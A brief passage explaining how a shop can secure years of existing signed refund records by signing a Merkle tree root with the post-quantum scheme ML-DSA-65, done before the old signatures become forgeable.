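The shop can protect its existing records without altering them. It can build a Merkle tree over the records and their original signatures, sign the root with ML-DSA-65 and send the signed root to the auditor. One new signature would cover years of refunds. The shop has to do this while forging the old signatures is still impractical, because a tree built later could include forgeries.
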